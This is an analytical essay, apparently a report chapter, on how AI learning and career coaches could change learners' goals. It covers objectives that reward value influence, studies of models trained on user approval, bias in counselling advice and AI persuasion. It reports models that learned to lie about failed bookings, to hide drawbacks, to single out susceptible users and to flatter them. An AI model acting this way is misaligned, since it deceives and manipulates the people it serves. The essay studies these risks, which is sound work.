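Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy that always does nothing. Under that policy, a person's values could still develop along different paths, each with some probability. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Influence in this sense need not be intended or harmful. For example, a coach that introduces a child to chemistry, which she then comes to love, has influenced her.

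This is close to what goal influence means for a coach. It is hard to apply to one person, because nobody can observe how Marit's life would have gone without the coach. Carroll and colleagues concede that the do-nothing policy is difficult to define in practice, and argue that designers should be more cautious when they have trouble defining it. A randomised trial can estimate the difference for a group, as the Leon trial did for the goals people wrote down after one conversation.

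Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can escape the problem by finding out what a person truly wants. Training methods infer values from ratings and choices, which mix lasting preferences with moods, mistakes and false beliefs, and a person may have no single set of values to find. The difficulties also arise in their analysis even though it assumes that the system knows every reward function exactly.

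### Ten terms with a coach

Elin, an invented classmate of Marit's, is 16 and values music above everything else. Each term her coach can support her music, steer her towards accountancy, or teach broad skills such as writing and statistics. One term of steering changes her values for good. Nothing else changes them. The numbers, also invented, show what a term of each is worth to her:

| One term of | While she values music | Once she values accountancy |
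|---|---|---|
| Support for music | 4 | 0 |
| Steering to accountancy | −2 | 7 |
| Broad skills | 3 | 2 |
| No coach | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the coach does the same thing for ten terms. Carroll and colleagues describe several ways to add up the results.

Real-time reward scores each term by the values Elin holds when it begins. Ten terms of music score 40 in total. Steering scores −2 in the first term, when she still values music, and 7 in each of the other nine, which totals 61. A coach trained to maximise her ratings as they come in would therefore turn her into an accountant. Developers use nearly the same objective when they train recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post to show next, to maximise total engagement over time.

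Final reward scores all ten terms by the values Elin has at the end. Steering then scores 70, because by that point she values accountancy and approves of even the first term. Steering also scores higher over a single term, by 7 to 4. A college that asked graduates whether their coach had served them well would be using a similar objective.

The initial-reward objective scores every term by the values Elin started with. Music scores 40 and steering −20, so this objective discourages steering. But suppose Elin loses interest in music after five terms, without any prompting, and comes to value accountancy. The objective still counts ten terms of music as 40, although the last five are now worth nothing to her. Five terms of accountancy would have been worth 35 to her. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

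A system that maximises a person's initial reward, judging outcomes by what the person wanted at the start, can also change that person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him dislike it. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy, because that is what he once wanted.

| Same action for ten terms | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward | Judged throughout by accountancy values | Desirability test |
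|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for music | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Fails |
| Steering to accountancy | 61 | 70 | −20 | 70 | Fails |
| Broad skills | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | Passes |
| No coach | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | Passes |

The last column shows the results of a test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as having no system under every set of values the person could come to hold. Having no coach scores 20 under Elin's music values and 10 under her accountancy values. The broad-skills policy passes, with scores of 30 and 20. Steering fails because it scores lower than having no coach under her music values, and support for music fails because it does so under her accountancy values.

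Support for music fails the test, which is odd because Elin wants it. The only objection comes from a version of her that, in this example, will exist only if the coach steers her. That objection matters because the test counts every set of values the system could bring about, including those nobody would want it to bring about.

The test also protects Elin less than it seems to if the coach can mix its actions. One term of steering followed by nine of broad skills scores 25 by her music values (−2 + 27) and 25 by her accountancy values (7 + 18). Both scores are higher than with no coach, so the plan passes, even though it changes what she wants for the rest of her life. She might object to that change despite the higher scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such an objection only indirectly, because its reward functions rate what happens to a person and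 do not directly rate a change in that person's values.

The 61 that steering earns under real-time reward is also flawed because it adds scores from two different sets of values as if they used the same scale. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced rates inaction 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after. Over ten steps, however, inaction earns 50 and constant influence earns 180, so real-time reward favours something the person never wants. A coach with this objective would gain by getting a learner to give higher ratings overall, even if the learner's preferences stayed the same.

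### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Three of the others would back Elin's music, each at a price.

One objective scores each term by the values the learner would have held without the coach. This allows for natural changes in her values, but the coach could never aim for better values than the ones she would have developed anyway. Another uses real-time reward but permits only policies that leave her values to develop exactly as they would have without the coach, so the coach could not awaken an interest she would not have found alone. The myopic objective counts only the next step's reward, so the coach ignores any later gains from steering her values, but it also cannot plan a course of lessons.

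Under a further objective, privileged reward, designers must choose one set of values as the correct one. If they choose music, the coach supports music, and if they choose accountancy, it steers the learner toward accountancy. The eighth objective picks, from the policies that pass the desirability test, one that cannot be improved for any set of values without a loss for another. Of the four repeated policies, it picks broad skills. Where a person's possible values conflict more sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes the test.

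Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They base this on small constructed examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real learners. They also point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose values count.

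They also do not recommend avoiding influence altogether, and write that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant. In one of their examples, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so encouraging either career passes the test. But the test does not determine which career to encourage, and a provider that earned commission from a cookery school could steer Taylor towards cooking for its own benefit. The section on legitimate influence discusses what would make such encouragement acceptable.

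### How far ahead the coach counts

Under real-time reward, steering Elin scores higher than music only if the coach counts at least four terms. With steering, she gets −2 instead of 4 in the first term, which is 6 lower, and 3 more than with music in every later term. The two options tie at 12 over three terms, and steering leads by 19 to 16 over four.

A longer horizon gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh any early loss of reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases like Elin's, with two sets of values and a change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough horizon, however much reward is lost at the start.

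Over a lifetime, even a very small advantage per term can be enough to favour steering. Suppose accountancy were worth only 4.1 a term to Elin after the change, against 4 for music before it. Steering would produce the higher total after 62 terms, or just under 21 years at three terms a year. No school would add up value over that long a period, but a coach meant to last for decades might.

A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing a learner's values takes a hundred conversations, a system trained on sequences of ten will never complete the change in training, so it cannot learn that the change increases its reward.

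The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal harm that appears only later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust in the site later. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A coach can make the same mistake with praise. Suppose overpraising Elin's weak work is worth 5 this term and honest criticism is worth 4 each term, but after a term of overpraise she stops believing the coach and every later term is worth 2. Overpraise scores higher over one term, but over two terms it totals 7, compared with 8 for honest criticism.

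Developers therefore cannot remove the incentive just by adjusting the horizon. Lengthening it from one term to ten stops the coach from flattering Elin but leads it to start steering her. A longer horizon corrects only the harms that eventually lower the reward, and successful steering doesn't lower it, because Elin goes on giving the coach 7 every term.

### Systems trained on users' approval

All of this is mathematics about imaginary learners. The experimental evidence comes from systems that developers trained to please users, mostly over single exchanges.

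*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early test. It trained a small, already safety-trained model from Meta to win approval from users played by other language models. In a booking task, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because this made users more likely to go ahead, and those who did rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

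That setting comes closest to influencing people's goals, because the model earned its reward by changing what they decided to do. Williams and colleagues admit that it is also among the least realistic, because the simulated users who went ahead always had a good experience.

The results for conversations about personal problems are more worrying for a coach. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to identify those users from information about their background and character, and behaved badly only with them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, did not change. Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model began talking people out of booking at all, which is harder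 to notice.

Training on approval had milder effects on real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rating signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Memory of the user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout.

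This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update included several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But it shows that a model can pass a trial based on what users like and still serve them badly.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This longer horizon should help with flattery that people tire of, but according to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, it could also increase the reward for changing what satisfies them.

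*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained partly on the heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1 per cent of its messages. The team chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the version that gave them none, and a version with a moderate weight received 9.7 per cent more. The model's tone became bubblier, and when training for hearts went too far, it added affectionate goodbyes that attracted them. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions that gave weight to hearts.

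*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more openly commercial aim. Meta built 15 versions of the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long trials, and the depth of engagement rose by up to 19.4 per cent. These characters exist for entertainment and company, so the results are only weak evidence about tutoring. But they show that a company can increase engagement quite reliably by choosing it as the target and measuring it every week.

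The live tests show that training a model on approval changes how it talks to people, and that the change can be bad for them. None of the tests measured whether people came to want different things, so the claim that this training would alter a learner's ambitions is still an inference.

### What the provider earns from

Carroll and colleagues found no safe objective even for a designer who cares only about the user. A coach's provider also needs income, and each source of income makes some learner goals more valuable to the provider than others.

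Suppose the provider earns a commission from an accountancy college, and its objective counts this as c points for every term of steering. Under initial reward or the myopic objective, music scores 4 and steering scores −2, so steering wins if c is greater than 6. Under real-time reward with a horizon of three terms, the two tied without a commission, so any commission makes steering win. An objective that protects Elin when it counts only her own judgement may no longer protect her once it also counts the provider's income.

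A coach rewarded for selling courses can gain by changing a learner's goals, and there is some evidence about what training for sales does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write product descriptions that simulated customers would prefer. Misrepresentation rose in every case, although it stayed uncommon. For one model, the training method that raised it most took it from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of descriptions. People preferred that version's descriptions to the untrained model's in 56 per cent of comparisons. The study tested single messages about electronics, whereas a coach that sells courses would have a record of the learner's worries and could advise her again after each purchase.

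A placement fee, which an employer pays when it hires a candidate, rewards the coach for moving Marit into a job quickly. The provider earns a fee if she takes a maintenance job at another plant, but may earn nothing if she trains as a teacher. The coach could sway her decision without saying anything false, by asking about her mortgage more often than about the apprentices she liked training. If the employer can reclaim the fee when she leaves within six months, the provider has a financial reason to care whether the job suits her during that period, but not afterward.

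A flat subscription that Marit pays herself gives the provider less reason to favour one career over another. It also rewards honesty to some extent, because a customer who finds that her coach misled her may cancel. But the income stops when she no longer needs advice, so the provider earns more if she adopts goals that are never finished, such as another certificate every year, than if she settles into work she likes.

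Engagement gives a similar reward with less of a check, because the provider earns from use even if the use achieves nothing. Someone torn between two careers probably writes to a coach more often than someone who has chosen. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) categorises manipulative patterns in language models, including drawing people into longer or repeated interaction and subtly steering them towards particular choices. A coach can do both by keeping someone undecided about their future.

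Public bodies and charities face the problem too. A college, for example, might reward a coach for keeping students enrolled. The Leon trial measured self-reported progress towards goals. A coach trained on that measure would receive more reward if it persuaded learners to set easier goals, and the learners might even be pleased with the results.

Competition may not correct this. Customers leave a provider when they are dissatisfied, but they may stay satisfied if their wishes have shifted towards what it sells. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this preference laundering, because the system's objectives come to look like the user's preferences. The paper gives no measurements to support its argument, but the concern carries some weight because it comes from supporters of personalisation.

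### What today's training leaves open

A fair objection is that nobody trains a model on years of one person's rewards. The live systems described above learned from reactions to single messages or were judged by week-long trials. Training pools feedback from many users to update one model they all share. Han and colleagues found very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, much harder to model than emojis. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but found training too unstable to produce much more harm than it did with one or two steps.

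The objection is right that current training gives a coach no direct way to learn a deliberate long-range plan, such as a 20-year strategy for turning a musician into an accountant.

But a coach can change someone slowly without planning to. If users approve of sympathy, the coach may agree with Elin that music is hopeless every time she has a bad lesson. Each reply is rewarded immediately, and the training doesn't measure how 50 such replies affect her ambitions. The section on dependence discusses evidence that users give higher ratings to some conversations that weaken their judgement.

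A model trained on many users together can still learn to treat them differently. Williams and colleagues' model learned a single policy from all its simulated users, and that policy included identifying the susceptible ones. A coach's long-term record would contain far more information about a learner than the short descriptions in their experiment. It might show, for example, that Marit gives in when someone expresses disappointment in her.

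The effective horizon may also be longer than it seems. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses each item separately, based on its predicted effect on a long-term measure such as total viewing time in a session. Its developers repeatedly deploy it, collect data on the results and retrain it. The researchers prove that under idealised conditions this process converges on the same policy as planning ahead for the whole period. Real systems may not converge on that policy, because their predictions are noisier and their users change. Still, if a provider repeatedly retrained its coach to choose replies that predict annual renewal, the coach could act as if it were planning for the whole year, even though it picks one reply at a time.

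The objection also overlooks that a coach could learn from a person without any change to its underlying model. A coach that keeps notes could record that Marit opens course pages when it mentions salaries, consult the note next time, and add to it for 20 years. Williams and colleagues suggest that memory features could let a user's feedback produce harmful behaviour that appears only with that user. Their experiments did not test this, and no study has followed it over years. An auditor could at least read such a note, which is not possible with a habit stored in the model's weights.

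## How biased advice narrows a learner's options

A coach can narrow a learner's options even when nobody profits from it and the coach isn't optimized to do it. Its language model may have learned stereotypes from its training text. The coach may predict a learner's future from what happened to people with similar records, many of whom had fewer opportunities. It may also keep showing her only what fits its record of her, so she never gets the chance to do anything that would correct it.

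A learner would find this bias hard to notice. If Elin asks for five courses, she gets five sensible suggestions and never sees the list the coach would have given a classmate from a richer family.

### What one label does to the advice

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested six models on 900 short descriptions of American school students. Each description came in 15 versions that differed only in a label. The control version said "a student", and the others named a race and gender, an income level or an immigrant background. The researchers told each model to act as an experienced school counsellor and pick one of four answers to questions such as whether the student should aim for a job or a good university. The models answered three questions about each version, giving 243,000 responses,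 which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

Bias here is the difference between a labelled student's average score and the control's. When the models had only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control on plans for life after school, and affluent students scored 0.39 above it. The two groups were almost one point apart on a scale that spans only three points.

The differences shrank when the descriptions contained facts. Across all groups, the average difference, regardless of direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", and 0.07 with grades, attendance and disciplinary records. One of the models, DeepSeek Reasoner, did not become less biased. The overall result favours a coach with a long-term record over a chatbot that knows a student only from one message. Marit's coach would have thousands of her answers, so it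 would not need to guess her ability from her parents' jobs. But the record would help less with questions that no test can settle, such as whether she would enjoy running a business.

Some results were the opposite of known human bias. Research has found that teachers underestimate Black students, but when the models were given only a label, they rated Black girls 0.37 points above the control for college. When a description was vague and negative, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the unlabelled student. Adamczyk and colleagues think training against prejudice probably overcorrected in some of these cases. The models also differed considerably, with GPT-5.2 showing little bias of any kind and Grok 4.1 Fast showing the widest gap between rich and poor students.

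A model's bias may also depend on its role. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four older open models decide on college applications from 30,000 invented students. The models favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with the same academic performance, especially when they had to explain their decisions. A poor student could therefore get discouraging advice from one model about a college whose own admissions model would have favoured her.

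All of these students were invented, and the counselling models could answer only with a single letter. Labels changed the models' advice, but the results don't show how much that would affect a real student's choice.

AI models can also give biased advice about where to study. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, collected more than 25,000 recommendations from three small open models for 360 invented applicants. The models favoured universities in rich countries, often matched courses to gender stereotypes, and repeatedly recommended the same institutions.

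### A preference for AI careers

Some biases push everyone in the same direction. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for the top five options in careers, fields of study, start-ups and investments, using questions that didn't mention AI. AI appeared in 61 per cent of the career lists and nearly all the study lists, usually in first place. That alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The questions were also about what was best "right now", which may encourage fashionable answers.

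The researchers therefore asked the models to estimate pay, which they could check against American visa filings. They matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for the others. When the researchers replaced a job's title with the matching AI title and kept every other detail the same, the estimate rose by 10.2 per cent. In the filings, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more.

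The salary filings give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for a type of job in an area, but employers may pay more. If AI employers exceed that rate by more than others do, some of the models' apparent error is a correct guess about actual pay. This problem doesn't affect another experiment, in which the models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular programmes had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes.

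A coach with this bias could treat all its users equally and still narrow their choices. If Marit at 41 is comparing a teaching qualification with an AI course, an inflated salary estimate for one of them could decide her choice. If millions of people get the same advice, they will compete for the same jobs.

### From the model's advice to the student's plan

People can ignore biased advice, so it matters whether the bias affects what they write and decide. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for an invented student described in a biography. The biographies came in pairs that were identical except for the name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, and others had help from a language model instructed either to avoid gender stereotypes or to follow them.

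An occupation counted as stereotyped if more than 60 per cent of the Americans who do it share the invented person's gender.

| Help with the essay | Essays | Stereotyped occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 42 | 30 (71.4%) |
| Neutral model | 41 | 16 (39.0%) |
| No model | 40 | 18 (45.0%) |

The biased model mainly affected plans for women. Participants who used it recommended female-dominated occupations for 70 per cent of the women, compared with 15 per cent among those who used the neutral model. None of the biased model's users reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions, and they rated the AI's influence on their recommendations slightly lower than the neutral group did.

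Some stereotypes remained with the neutral model. Participants who used it gave male-dominated occupations to about 60 per cent of both men and women. This lowers the score in the table because a male-dominated job for a woman doesn't count as stereotyped.

Hossain and colleagues made their model biased on purpose, so the 71.4 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary assistants behave this way. The participants were also planning someone else's life in a single session. They might have resisted more if the career had been their own, although a person who is unsure what she wants may have few firm preferences to weigh against the advice.

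### Predictions from people with similar records

A coach can narrow a learner's options by predicting accurately, even if its language model contains no stereotypes. Suppose that 100 students with school records like Elin's started engineering degrees and 30 finished. The coach tells the next 100 such students that their chance is 30 per cent, and half of them choose something else. If those who go ahead are typical, 15 will finish. A developer who retrains the coach on the share of all such students who finish an engineering degree will get 15 per cent, partly because of the coach's own advice. If the developer counted only the students who started, the figure would still be 30 per cent.

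Even the original 30 per cent is based on past results. It might reflect weak maths teaching at schools like Elin's, and extra tuition could raise it. The coach could respond to a low figure by offering tuition or by suggesting an easier course.

For years, college advising software has influenced where students apply. More than 40 per cent of American high-school students have had access to Naviance, which shows them the grades and test scores of schoolmates who applied to a college and whether they got in. In 2021 the economist Christine Mulhern found that students shifted their applications towards colleges for which they could see this information, especially when it suggested a high chance of admission. Disadvantaged students responded most. Information about colleges in their own state made them more likely to attend a four-year college, but some features of the display put students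 off selective colleges.

Other software scores college students by their predicted risk of not graduating. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup examined scores from one such system, sold by EAB, that used race as a predictor at some universities. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the system labelled Black men high risk 3.9 times as often as white men, and Black women 2.8 times as often as white women. Advisers could see the labels, and critics feared this would lead them to steer Black students out of maths and science. The Markup did not measure how many students changed subjects because of the labels.

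An accurate score may not do much good either. In 2023 Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of dropout predictions in Wisconsin's public schools. The predictions accurately ranked students by risk, but the researchers could not rule out that the system had no effect on graduation rates. They argued that schools could have directed help equally well using information about schools and districts instead of individual scores.

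Chawla, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4CAREER*, a proposal for a research workshop, that career systems should widen people's options rather than predict "fit". They worry about signals that accumulate from one stage of school to the next. A lifelong coach would make that accumulation easier because it would carry every score forward itself.

### A record that confirms itself

Selective suggestions can preserve a wrong label, and they can also make a record one-sided when a learner's interests are evenly balanced. Suppose Marit, at 19, is equally interested in electronics and programming, and her record contains one course she has opened in each. The coach picks the field of each new suggestion at random, with the odds of each field proportional to the number of courses she has opened in it, and she opens whatever the coach suggests. If the first suggestion is electronics, her record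 then has two electronics courses and one programming course, so the next suggestion is twice as likely to be electronics as programming.

When the record reaches 100 courses, every split from 99 to 1 to 1 to 99 is equally likely, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least 80 of the courses belong to one field. (Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.) Such a record would mostly reflect luck in the first few suggestions, even though it would look like strong evidence of what Marit likes.

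The coach mistakenly counts the courses the learner opened without considering which ones it offered. She opened every course it showed her in both fields, so her interest in each is the same. A coach could detect this if it logged its own suggestions. It could also make a few suggestions at random to keep getting evidence about fields it would otherwise stop showing.

Real learners reject some suggestions, which gives a coach more information than it has in this example. But a learner can't accept or reject an option she never sees, so the problem is worst for interests that Marit hasn't yet had a chance to develop.

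Language models complicate this further because a stored profile can affect answers to unrelated questions. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding a user profile to memory significantly changed performance on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models. Answers changed more often when the profile described a disadvantaged person. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) points out that people often express prejudices as personal history. If Marit says after a bad week that women never last in her trade, the coach might store her remark as a fact.

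### How small effects could compound

Suppose that biased advice cuts a student's chance of staying on a demanding path, such as the one from advanced maths to an engineering career, by 5 per cent at each of eight decisions. A student with a 90 per cent chance of continuing now has an 85.5 per cent chance. A study would need more than 800 students in each group to detect that difference reliably at a single decision. Yet after eight decisions, the share of those who would have stayed and are still there is:

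0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

A third of them have left. This calculation assumes that the cut is the same for everyone at every decision, whatever happened before, and that nobody who leaves comes back. Other assumptions give very different results.

| What happens at the eight decisions | Share still on the path |
|---|---|
| 5% cut each time, and nobody returns | 66% |
| 5% cut each time, and one in five of those who have left return at each later decision | 82% |
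| One student in ten has a 50% cut each time, and the others have none | 90% |
| The cut starts at 5% and grows by one percentage point each time | 49% |

In the third case the average cut at the first decision is still 5 per cent, but the bias repeatedly affects the same few students. The total loss is much smaller, although almost everyone in the susceptible tenth leaves. An audit that reported only averages could miss the losses in that group.

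The last case might result from a self-confirming record. If Elin drops advanced maths after one discouraging suggestion, then at the next decision the coach has less evidence of her ability and more reason to suggest something easier. In human schools, teachers with different opinions interrupt this process. A single coach that advises her at all eight decisions would repeat its mistakes.

Nobody has measured whether any AI adviser causes a 5 per cent cut. The size of any cut would depend partly on how much a conversation with AI can influence people.

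### How far AI can move people

AI can move people quite far in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, had time to prepare and could earn cash prizes. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

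The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A learner who asks her coach about a career might likewise be impressed by the length of the answer.

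Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months after their conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about giving. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after one month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect faded within a week.

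One reason may be that people go back to the friends, news and habits that shaped their earlier views. But some effects last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after a reflective conversation and found no decline in the change it produced. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found an effect after two weeks, but in only about 50 people. Two weeks is still very short compared with a career.

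Changing someone's attitude also may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between changes in attitude and changes in behaviour, and the information-heavy approach that changed attitudes most had little effect on behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but that neither kind of adviser changed how much people donated.

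Personal advice may have more effect, because people ask for it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of advice from GPT-4o with 2,302 British adults. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with it for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. The figure was still 60 per cent for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

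Unlike any of these experiments, a coach can return to a subject for years. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves Elin 10 points towards accountancy and that 40 per cent of any shift remains by the next one. Her total shift would eventually cycle between about 7 points before each conversation and about 17 after it. Under these assumptions, repetition maintains the influence but doesn't increase it without limit. It is also unclear whether a coach's memory of her would add much. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people daily conversations about relationships for five days and found that several changes in how they saw and used the AI came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation.

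Even if a coach's influence fades, the learner has little protection when a decision is hard to undo. If Elin talks to her coach the week she must choose her subjects, she may lose her enthusiasm for accountancy by spring but still be enrolled in it.

### Evidence from schools over decades

Schools have steered children for much longer than AI has, and some research on the effects covers whole careers. Many countries sort pupils into academic and vocational tracks, and in the 1970s Finland raised the age of sorting from 11 to 16. Tuomas Pekkarinen, Roope Uusitalo and Sari Kerr reported in 2009 that the reform weakened the link between fathers' and sons' earnings by about 23 per cent, which suggests that early sorting had kept some children at their parents' economic level.

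A German study seems to conflict with the Finnish finding. Germany sorts pupils at about age 10, and those who are young for their school year are less likely to enter the academic track. In 2017 Christian Dustmann, Patrick Puhani and Uta Schönberg used differences in birth date to compare similar pupils and found that the initial track had no lasting effect on their wages or employment. This is probably because many of those in the wrong track switched later. The result applies to pupils near the borderline, whereas the Finnish reform changed schooling for everyone, so both findings can be true. The German case resembles the table row in which people return to the path, and it suggests that routes back matter as much as the accuracy of the first recommendation.

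Teachers' expectations are the closest human parallel to a coach's learner model. Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyung Min Kang used a survey of American tenth-graders in which two teachers predicted how far each student would go in education. The researchers compared cases where the two teachers disagreed, and estimated that a 10 per cent higher expectation raised the chance of completing college by about 1.2 per cent. White teachers were more optimistic about white students than about Black students. Most teachers were too optimistic, and students benefited from that optimism. A coach that replaced it with an accurate forecast could therefore leave some students worse off.

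Expectations can also influence which path a student takes. In 2019 the economist Michela Carlana found that Italian girls did worse in maths when their maths teacher held stronger gender stereotypes. These girls also chose less demanding high schools, in line with their teachers' recommendations.

But these effects don't necessarily compound. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in a 2005 review that self-fulfilling expectations in classrooms are real but usually small, and more likely to fade than to accumulate, although they may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. In an earlier analysis of 18 experiments, Stephen Raudenbush found that false information about pupils' potential had little effect once teachers had known them for more than two weeks, by which time the teachers had their own evidence. Labels likewise seem to have little effect on a language model that also receives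 grades and attendance figures.

Pupils usually get new teachers every year, so mistaken expectations can fade. A coach that never forgets and is never replaced would remove that protection, so the reassuring findings about classrooms may not apply to it.

### Learners who have no counsellor

The alternative to a biased coach is often no professional advice. American state schools have more than 350 pupils for every counsellor, and many countries have far fewer counsellors per pupil. A teenager without one will probably ask her family, who can describe only the jobs they know. Even a coach that suggested careers in AI too often might introduce her to ten occupations she had never heard of.

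Good guidance can help learners enter more demanding schools. Carlana, Eliana La Ferrara and Paolo Pinotti reported in 2022 on an Italian programme that offered tutoring and career counselling to randomly chosen immigrant pupils. Boys in the programme became as likely to enter demanding high schools as Italian boys of similar ability. Girls, who had not been behind to begin with, showed no significant change. Part of the boys' gain came from better recommendations by their teachers. People ran this programme, so whether an AI coach could achieve the same results would still need testing.

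Information alone may do much less. In 2021, Oded Gurantz and colleagues reported that a national American experiment sent college information to hundreds of thousands of students from low- and middle-income families but barely changed where they enrolled. A list of options may therefore not be enough, though a coach could also answer questions and help with applications.

Learners with the fewest alternatives may also get the least suitable advice. Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, asked six models about entry-level computing careers in ten African countries. The models consistently covered technical skills such as programming, but their 60 answers averaged only 35.4 per cent for awareness of local industries, languages and policies. Such an answer could still help a student in Benin or Zambia learn what a cloud engineer does, but it would be much less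 help in deciding whether to spend her family's savings on the training, because that depends on which employers near her are hiring.

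## Dependence on the coach

A learner who can weigh advice for herself has some protection against a biased coach. Years of relying on the coach could weaken that ability and leave her worse at the tasks the coach helped her with.

Dependence can take at least three forms. If Marit depends on the coach for a skill, she does a task worse without it than if she had never used it. If she depends on its judgement, she can't decide what is true, what matters to her or what to do without asking it. If she is attached to it, she wants its company for its own sake and finds it hard to stop talking to it, whether or not the conversations help her. These forms can occur separately. An engineer may depend on software for calculations without being attached to it, and a lonely student may become attached to a coach whose advice she ignores.

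Relying on a coach is often harmless. People in the Leon trial felt accountable to a coach, which is a mild form of reliance and does no damage if it helps someone finish a course. It would be a problem if that person could no longer start anything unless someone was going to ask about it.

### Practice with AI, then a test without it

To show that people depend on AI for a skill, researchers have to test them without the AI and compare them with people who learned without it. A drop in performance when the AI is taken away isn't enough evidence, because anyone does long division more slowly without a calculator.

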